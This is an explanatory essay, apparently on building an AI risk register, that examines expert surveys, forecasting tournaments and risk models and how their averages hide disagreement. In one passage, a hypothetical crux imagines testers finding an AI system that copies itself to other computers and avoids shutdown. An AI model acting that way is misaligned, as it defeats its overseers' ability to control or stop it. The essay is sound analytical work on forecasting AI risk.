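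To carry the uncertainty through to the total, the team fits a curve to each expert's low, high and best values for each factor. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get one possible total. The results form a distribution of possible damages in which every expert has equal weight. If the experts fall into two camps, the distribution can have two peaks that show the split, but readers won't see it if the register records only the average.

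Drawing every value from the same expert matters more than it might seem. Imagine two experts and an attack with two steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Expert Y | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average of each step | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Both experts think the attack has a 9% chance, but a compiler who averaged their estimates for each step before combining the steps would report 25%. SaferAI's method would correctly give 9%. The experts also disagree about which defence is already working, and, as with the three conditions for loss of control, this disagreement is visible in their estimates for each step but not in their totals.

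Splitting a harm into steps can also make a modest disagreement look large. If one expert gives each of five steps an 80% chance and another gives each 50%, their totals are 33% and 3%. Neither may have realised how far apart they were, and they might have given closer answers if asked directly about the whole attack. Murray and colleagues discuss the trade-off involved in splitting. Small steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most, but they leave out routes that an expert would have considered when judging the whole attack. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same step, so that the combined figures describe no coherent attack.

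The cyberattack results show how quickly differences between experts' estimates can multiply. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached estimated one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities, which can't go above 100%. At least three-quarters of the simulated damage totals were below the mean, or "expected", total. An owner who budgeted for the mean would be paying largely for the small share of very high totals, which may be sensible but should be a deliberate choice.

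The team also asked a language model to play five different cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying three quantities that are each 70% too low gives a total that is too low by a factor of about 37, and Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also disagreed less among themselves than the human experts did. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts for the effect of AI, so the published ranges for those scenarios probably understate how much real experts would disagree.

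A review can hide disagreement too. For the figures without AI, an expert only checked numbers that the team had chosen. As a test, the team planted three false figures, and the reviewer objected to all of them. For one step, the team had replaced its original estimate of 50% with 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. Because he hadn't made an independent estimate first, it is unclear whether 60% was his own view or the planted figure had pulled his answer upwards.

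Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also warn that the method handles extreme losses poorly, because experts describe their uncertainty about the average attack, not the chance of an extremely expensive one. This is a serious gap for a register of catastrophic risks. The team hopes the method will also work for loss of control, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks and doesn't say the same of bias or lost jobs.

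### What risk modellers still dispute

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) presents the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, so some of the problems it lists are ones they found in their own methods. There is still no agreed way to represent the path from an AI system to a harm, and two groups that model the same scenario with different structures may struggle even to compare their answers.

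Modellers also disagree about how much detail to include. Participants doubted that extra complexity is worth it when the data are so poor, because a detailed model can look precise even though it is based on guesses. Adding factors also increases the number of pairs that might move together, from ten pairs with five factors to 45 with ten. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. This assumption can cause large errors. If five steps each have a 50% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%, but if a single unknown, such as the AI system's general ability, decides all five together, the chance is 50%.

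The choice of experts is also disputed. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Some participants thought generalist forecasters with good records could partly fill the gap, while others doubted this would work for such technical and new questions. AI systems that simulate experts are cheap and don't get tired, but using them to estimate the danger of AI is circular, and more capable ones might even slant their answers. Policymakers may also distrust their estimates, however accurate.

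These questions would be easier to settle if anyone could check the models against outcomes, but Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can show a catastrophe model is valid without the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent. They suggest testing parts of a model with uplift studies and checking whether the answer changes much when an uncertain input changes. The second method measures how fragile a result is but can't show that it is right.

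The participants came closest to consensus on keeping several models of the same risk instead of looking for a single best one. Jackson and colleagues would average the models' results, citing weather forecasting, where analysts weight each model by its track record. Catastrophe models have no such record, so a compiler who averages their results faces the same problem as when averaging the three experts' estimates.

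Comparing the models seems more useful than averaging them. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models could give very different estimates of annual damage and still produce the same ranking of the available safeguards. An owner with a fixed budget could then buy the top-ranked safeguard without deciding which estimate is right. A register could support this by listing, for each safeguard, the experts who would recommend it and the models whose results would support it.

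## What did the largest expert ranking of AI risks find, and what do its averages leave out?

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is the closest so far to a full set of likelihood and severity entries for AI risks. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains in the MIT classification. For 18 of these, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was 10% or more. Copying only these averages into a register would leave out most of the disagreement among the experts.

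The experts answered online between September and November 2025, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. To take part, they needed two years' experience working on AI risk or three substantial research contributions. About 45% worked at universities, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. After the first and second rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and each other's anonymous comments, and could revise their estimates.

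For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, publishes the full scale, which covers ten types of harm. Three of them look like this:

| Level | People | Money | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
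| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to rate it by whichever type reached the highest level. They answered for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments would add no new AI-specific safeguards, and in the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

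### What the experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity, a score from 1 to 5. The table gives their top five, with the average chance of catastrophe in each scenario. The 7% figure for false information with mitigations comes from PPC Land, a trade news site, and the other figures come from the paper.

| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
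|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 7% |

The first three risks tie and the fifth is 0.05 points behind, so their order means little. The first and third also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers the same abilities whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in either category.

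With mitigations, the mean severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. No risk had less than a 5% chance.

The figure for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, the largest proportional drop in the table. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall and that some mitigations may already be under way, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that experts think AI races are fairly easy to calm down. They also deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so one expert may have pictured a voluntary code and another a treaty. One participant asked how much of the difference between scenarios came from people's preference for round numbers, such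 as five or ten points.

The experts also generally rated AI users and the wider public as most vulnerable to the risks, and gave most of the responsibility for addressing them to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. The responsibility ratings could help a compiler fill in a register's "owner" field, though some of the disagreement was about what "responsible" means. One expert gave regulators little responsibility for fraud, arguing that a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle most of the disagreement about vulnerability, but that most of the disagreement about responsibility is a matter of values.

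### The interval is not the range of opinion

The interval in "21.5% (16.9–26.4%)" shows roughly how much the average might have moved if the team had recruited a different set of similar experts. It does not mean that most experts gave answers between 17% and 26%. With a hundred times as many experts and the same mix of opinions, the interval for dangerous capabilities would shrink from about ten points wide to about one, although the experts would disagree just as much.

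Saeri and colleagues have posted their data online, but the paper and its supplement give intervals for the means and not the spread of individual answers. A reader can estimate the spread from the width of an interval and the number of experts. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, is approximately:

standard deviation = (width of interval / 3.92) × √(number of experts)

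For dangerous capabilities, the interval is 9.5 points wide and 120 people said they had relevant expertise, so the standard deviation is about 27 points. The same calculation for the other four gives:

| Risk | Experts | Mean chance of catastrophe | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 29 points |
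| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 29 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 20 points |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 20 points |

These figures are rough. If a fifth of each panel dropped out before answering, the true standard deviations would be about a tenth smaller, but each would still be larger than the corresponding mean.

Nobody can give an answer below 0%, so a spread that large usually means a minority of very high answers is pulling the mean up. Suppose four-fifths of a panel said 8% and the other fifth said 75%. The mean would be 21.4% and the standard deviation about 27 points, almost exactly the published figures for dangerous capabilities, though the real answers were surely more varied. The panel's median would be 8%, and four-fifths of its members would put the risk below the 10% line that most accounts of the study mention.

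The mean may still be the right number to act on, but a reader would want to know whether 120 people each saw a one-in-five chance or a small, very worried group raised the average. After three rounds, the spread probably doesn't come only from careless first answers.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their discussion of limitations, reporting that disagreement about severity was "biggest in the tails". Experts' overall scores clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply over how many points to give "catastrophic". The paper also says disagreement was greater for risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's), dangerous capabilities and power centralization, than for those with some precedent, such as cybercrime. The pattern is less clear in the table, where weapons and cyberattacks have about as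 large a spread as power centralization. That may be because the weapons and cyberattacks category combines ordinary hacking with AI-designed bioweapons, which have no precedent.

Saeri and colleagues are less careful in interpreting the average distributions, which put a lot of weight on both the middle levels and the catastrophic one. This pattern could arise because each expert spread their points widely, or because one group put nearly everything on "substantial" and another put nearly everything on "catastrophic". They take it to suggest "uncertainty about the magnitude of harm rather than its occurrence", which would be right in the first case. In the second, most experts would be fairly sure about the magnitude but would disagree with each other, as in panel B.

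For the vulnerability and responsibility ratings, the team's rule for consensus required, among other things, that at least 90% of answers lie within one point of the median. They set no rule for severity because they considered standard thresholds unsuitable for answers given as distributions. That seems reasonable, but they could have reported the median and quartiles of the catastrophe estimates, or the share of experts who gave less than 1%. A compiler could learn more about disagreement from any of these than from the interval.

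### Different people rated different risks

Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. This is sensible, since a specialist in hiring discrimination may know little about malware, but it means that differences in the ranking may partly reflect who rated each risk. The number of people claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

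Suppose two risks are equally dangerous, but people who study the first tend to be alarmed by it, while people who study the second do so mainly because their employers must comply with the law. The first group might say 20% and the second 8%. Ranking the risks by those averages would put the first one higher because of who chose to study it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own fields, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

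A separate question avoids this problem. All the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. No risk won a majority. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%, disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each. ("Loss of consensus reality" means that personalised misinformation leaves people unable to agree on basic facts.)

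Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may pick risks outside their own field because those risks are prominent in the news, or that they may care about something the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation seems at least partly right. One expert chose overreliance because people could gradually lose their critical judgement and find the change very hard to reverse. None of the scale's ten types of harm covers lost skills, loneliness or emotional dependence. An expert who thought AI companions were damaging millions of lives would have to express this as injuries, financial losses or violations of rights, or give a low score.

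The severity ratings come from people who claim relevant knowledge and follow a detailed scale, but a different panel rates each risk. For concern, the same group considers every risk, but each person decides what "concerned" means. A register could print both ranks and flag the risks where they differ a lot, so that the owner of the overreliance entry would know its low severity rank may be due to the scale's design.

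### What counts as a catastrophe?

The catastrophic level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If we value each life at $10 million, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Two experts could therefore both give a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe while one is thinking of a very expensive year of cybercrime and the other of a pandemic.

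The political threshold is hard to compare with either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths than to one million. The experts also had to rate each risk by the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a risk counted as catastrophic if just one of the ten types reached that level.

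The comments show that some experts were thinking of financial losses. One wrote that cyberattacks already cause more economic damage per year than the catastrophic level requires. Another comment makes the same claim about AI-enabled scams, but gives the threshold as $20 billion a year, a fifth of the figure in the published scale. The $20 billion figure also appears in comments on cyberattacks and discrimination. The comments are anonymous, so one person may have written them all. Still, at least one participant seems to have used the wrong threshold and so considered the "catastrophe by 2030" to be happening already.

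Some of the spread in the answers therefore probably comes from experts defining the harm differently. An expert who counts existing cybercrime might give 90%, while one thinking of mass deaths might give 2%, even if they expect the same future. More research on AI wouldn't bring their answers together, but asking separately about deaths and financial losses would.

In a trial with six experts, the team found that the original $10 billion threshold for the level above "severe" was too low, because some current losses already exceeded it, and raised it to $100 billion. But they left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so an expert who expected losses of $50 billion had no level to choose. One participant asked which level to use for losses in that range. The team decided that a sixth level would make the survey too demanding, which is understandable given how many risks and scenarios people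 had to rate. Without one, some experts presumably rounded up and others down.

### A score on which very different risks tie

The ranking depends on a calculation that MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains. Each level gets a number, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, and the score is the average of those numbers weighted by the points:

score = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

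If the points are 20% negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic, the score is 2.55. The formula gives each step between levels the same value, so the step from negligible to minor counts as much as the step from severe to catastrophic.

Take two risks:

- Risk X is certain to cause substantial harm, so it scores 3.
- Risk Y has a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe, so it also scores 3.

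X costs at most $100 million, while Y has an expected cost of at least $50 billion, which is at least 500 times as much. An organisation that ranked them by the score would give a bad product recall the same priority as a 50% chance of a global disaster.

This happens because each financial level is about a hundred times larger than the one below it. Averaging the level numbers therefore roughly averages the number of zeros in the loss, much as the geometric mean of odds averages experts on a log scale. Extreme outcomes count for far less than they would in an ordinary average of dollars or deaths. If risks were ranked by expected loss instead, the probability of catastrophic outcomes would almost entirely determine the ranking. A 12.8% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $12.8 billion, which is more than the $10 billion at the top of the severe level.

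The choice affects the published top five, which includes false information, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, but excludes misalignment (about 17% before mitigations and 9% after), governance failure (14%) and environmental harm (17%, according to PPC Land). False information presumably ranks higher because experts gave it more points in the middle of the scale. Counting those points is reasonable when ranking everyday harm, but odd for a list that people use to identify the most likely catastrophes.

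The project's online dashboard partly fixes this, because readers can see all five levels for each risk and re-sort the list. One of its charts plots the severity score against the chance of "substantial" harm or worse, and labels the risks in the top right corner as needing immediate attention. The threshold for substantial harm is low, at $1 million. One participant pointed out that if AI put 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year out of work for a year, the loss would exceed that threshold. It would be $10 million. Both axes are also calculated from the same 100 points, so a risk that scores high on one will tend to score high on the other.

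### The risk missing from the charts

The experts rated 24 risks, but the paper's main charts leave out AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer or have rights. None of the ten types of harm includes harm to AI systems. For AI welfare, experts were told to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate, but many found this difficult.

Their comments suggest that they answered different questions. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought that if there was one, people might instantly cause more suffering than all factory farming ever has. Another was mainly worried that people would make harmful decisions because they wrongly believed that AI systems could suffer. An average of those two answers would have no clear meaning.

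Saeri and colleagues were right not to chart the AI welfare ratings. They put them in the supplement and warn readers not to take low scores as a judgement that the subject is unimportant. But they still include AI welfare when they report that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophe. If the ratings are too muddled to chart, they should be left out of that headline count too. A register could keep the row for AI welfare and write "no usable estimate" in it, with a sentence explaining why, so that readers know the experts considered the risk.

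### Do the estimates match anyone else's?

Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts specialize in AI risk but have no proven forecasting records, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They defend the choice by arguing that generalists lack the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical categories. This argument is a good reason to trust the experts on which risks differ and why, but a weaker reason to trust their percentages.

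Saeri and colleagues also report that the estimates are "broadly consistent" with those on forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. This is a very loose test, since any forecast from 2% to 100% would be consistent with an estimate of 20%. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That question's threshold is a thousandth of the study's for deaths but twice the study's for financial losses. Forecasting tournaments used a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths and produced far lower figures, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this makes comparison difficult. These comparisons therefore provide little external check on the study's numbers.

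One outside criticism questions whether the probabilities show that AI increases the risks. Commenting on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the results, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them because people are building it into everything. The thread contains no reply from Slattery.

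Grilo has a point, because a participant had raised much the same problem during the study. This expert asked whether the survey meant the total harm involving AI or the difference from a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients couldn't get, it is unclear how many of the deaths to attribute to the formula.

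The two scenarios don't show how much risk AI adds, since AI is present in both. The team could have asked for a third estimate, of the same harm without AI, as SaferAI did when it gave its experts a 25% starting figure for malware attacks. If experts put the chance of a cyber catastrophe at 21% with AI and 15% without, AI would add six percentage points, and the risk's owner might do better to spend money on ordinary computer security. For misalignment, the figure without AI is zero by definition, so Grilo's objection doesn't apply there. It matters much more for fraud, inequality and environmental harm.

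### When averages become headlines

The paper includes most of the caveats a careful reader needs, but the summaries left out most of them. *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that one in five of the scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but the 21.5% is an average probability, not a share of scientists. The project's own guide to its dashboard, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity & Concern*, makes a similar mistake when it describes the bars as showing "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". The experts allocated points among the levels instead of choosing one. An average of 20% for "catastrophic" could mean that 100 experts each put 20 points there, or that 20 experts put all their points there and the other 80 put none.

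Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds of dangerous weapons abilities or mass harm from AI at one in five, and warned that the result "could kill millions". Its first sentence left out that the catastrophe could be purely financial, although the article gave the full definition further down. The title is also wrong, because the five risks are the ones with the highest severity scores, and misalignment has a higher chance of catastrophe than two of them.

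The 10% line also carries more weight than it deserves. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues call it a reference level, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could move risks across it. The estimate for false information could fall below it through sampling error alone, since its interval starts at 8.9%. Yet they also write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", citing guidelines for US dams. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). He is surely right that nobody would accept a 10% chance of a nuclear disaster, but engineers can base an estimate for a dam on its design and the record of similar dams, while the AI figure is an average of opinions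 that differ enormously.

The study did not ask experts for the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, and its figures for 24 risks can't be combined to give one. In the University of Queensland (2026) press release, Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, says there is at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI unless something changes. That is cautious, because if we accept the panels' averages, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 21.5% or more, since 21.5% is the average for dangerous capabilities alone. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But the risks are not independent, and several categories could include the same disaster. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers advise against adding the figures up.

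## When should opposing groups of experts be reported separately?

A compiler who suspects that an average combines two camps can report each camp separately. With the figures from Rosenberg and colleagues, the entry would read "concerned group 20%, sceptical group 0.12%" instead of "10%". Separate figures are more informative if the camps exist, but misleading if the compiler created the camps by choosing where to divide the experts. The best evidence about camps in AI comes from two Forecasting Research Institute projects in which groups argued for weeks or months and still disagreed.

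### A tournament that changed few minds

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources between June and October 2022. They worked in teams over four stages, explained their reasons and revised their forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for good reasoning. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so for long-run questions they also rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say.

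Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates for 2100:

| Outcome caused by AI | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 0.38% |

About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered these questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs because they would not soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation,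 but it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger comes later.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, some participants blamed the format, citing slow feedback, hurried notes and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

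### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The follow-up project dealt with several of these complaints. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and knowledgeable generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls, usually with a moderator.

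The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate didn't cause all of that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

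Opponents in other fields don't always persuade each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How much could new evidence settle?

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Together with the participants, they came up with about 250 ideas, collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 and chose four for about an hour's work each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be "yes" and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it was.

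Here is a made-up example. Suppose that by 2030 testers may find an AI system that can copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown:

| | Chance that testers find one | Risk now | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned expert | 60% | 25% | 28% | 20.5% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |

The two are 24 percentage points apart now. They would be 25 points apart if testers found such a system and 20 if they didn't. If we put the chance of finding one at 40%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 22 points, so resolving this crux would reduce the disagreement by about 8% on average.

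One of the best cruxes in the real study did slightly worse. This crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find such abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be strong cruxes, although people argue about them constantly.

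In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to identify which events would change their minds about AI risk. The resulting questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as those the researchers took from forecasting platforms, so a compiler shouldn't just copy the platforms' existing questions.

A crux that closes only 5% of a gap can still matter to the owner of a risk, who cares about decisions more than percentage points. In the example above, suppose a safeguard costs 2% of the loss it would prevent. The concerned expert would buy it today, but the sceptic would not. If testers found the dangerous system, the sceptic's estimate would rise from 1% to 3% and both would buy, even though their estimates would be slightly further apart than before. It is therefore worth recording which findings would change each group's decision, as well as how far they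 would close the gap.

The two groups also want different evidence. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's views were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Research that answers one group's questions may therefore not change the other group's views. This summer's incident at OpenAI, which the UN's AI panel examined in September, is probably closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything they had seen by 2023, and it would be useful to ask both groups again.

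Most of the gap concerns things that nobody will observe by 2030. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes, including a halving of the population, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. A compiler who chose that question would record a modest difference instead of the more than hundredfold gap on existential catastrophe by 2100.

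### Who has been right so far?

The tournament also included short-run questions, and AI has improved faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
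|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For someone with no initial preference between the two groups' views of AI progress, the Olympiad result alone would favour the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to one, which is valid only if the results are independent. All four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so four to one is probably more accurate.

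The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes. The superforecasters said 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which proved right for AI but not for carbon capture.

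Forecasters' short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk. The people who best forecast the next three years included some who were worried about long-term risk and some who were not.

The tournament's other measure of skill, predicting fellow participants' answers, seems to support the sceptics. The five AI experts who did best on it put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. But five is a very small sample, and Hadshar notes that the superforecasters beat the experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Predicting colleagues' answers is also a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

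Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, especially over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another survey, in which the median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The same people's forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low.

### The old dividing line has faded

The institute now runs a larger panel, in which 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy answer monthly surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the first surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though the superforecasters expected slightly slower progress.

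By spring 2026 the superforecasters had largely caught up with the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the gap between the groups' average ratings of how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale that goes up to 10, shrank from 0.36 points to 0.17 in nine months. It shrank because the superforecasters raised their ratings more. The superforecasters also expect some milestones sooner. Their median date for AI to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours is 2028, while the experts' is 2030.

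Superforecasters are now more worried than experts about some harms. In a survey that ended in June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the experts' median was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The institute's summary doesn't include superforecaster figures for that question, so experts could still be more worried about the worst outcomes.

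For AI progress over the next few years, it is sensible to combine the two groups' forecasts and allow for the chance that both underestimate its speed. Pooling works well on such questions; in the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. For catastrophe by 2100, neither group has a track record that justifies ignoring the other.

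Estimates also need dates. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Superforecasters on the newer panel see an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, expect it around 2047. The definitions of AGI differ somewhat, but a register that still gives 0.38% as "the superforecasters' view" probably understates their current concern.

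### What separate figures add

A reader who sees only the 10% midpoint between Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups can't work out what either group expects to happen, or what evidence would change its mind. This is a better objection to averaging the groups than the common one that an average describes nobody's view, which is slightly too strong in this case. By the end, no sceptic put the risk above 2%, but the concerned participants ranged from 2.4% to 55%, so one of them may well have been close to 10%.

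Reporting the groups separately also lets readers see when people who disagree about a probability agree about what to do. One sceptic argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. When the tournament's participants divided an imaginary extra $10,000 among existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. A register that includes both groups' figures should also include this agreement, because a minister who saw only "3%" and "0.38%" might assume that the superforecasters would spend the money elsewhere.

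### How two columns can mislead

False balance means presenting two positions as if they had similar support when they don't. Two equal columns can make five dissenters in a hundred look like half the field, and the phrase "some experts believe" can mislead in a similar way. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people for each side because they wanted an even debate, so their study can't show how common each view is. A register that includes their figures should give the size of each group and explain how the organisers chose the participants.

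A headcount helps only if the people counted are a fair sample. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a serious threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 12%, while the newer, broader panel of experts gave 10% even if AI progresses rapidly. The questions differ and were asked four years apart, but different recruitment plausibly explains part of the gap.

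The groups' labels should also be accurate. Calling Rosenberg and colleagues' groups "forecasters" and "experts" would be wrong, because two of the sceptics were domain experts and several of the concerned participants had strong forecasting records.

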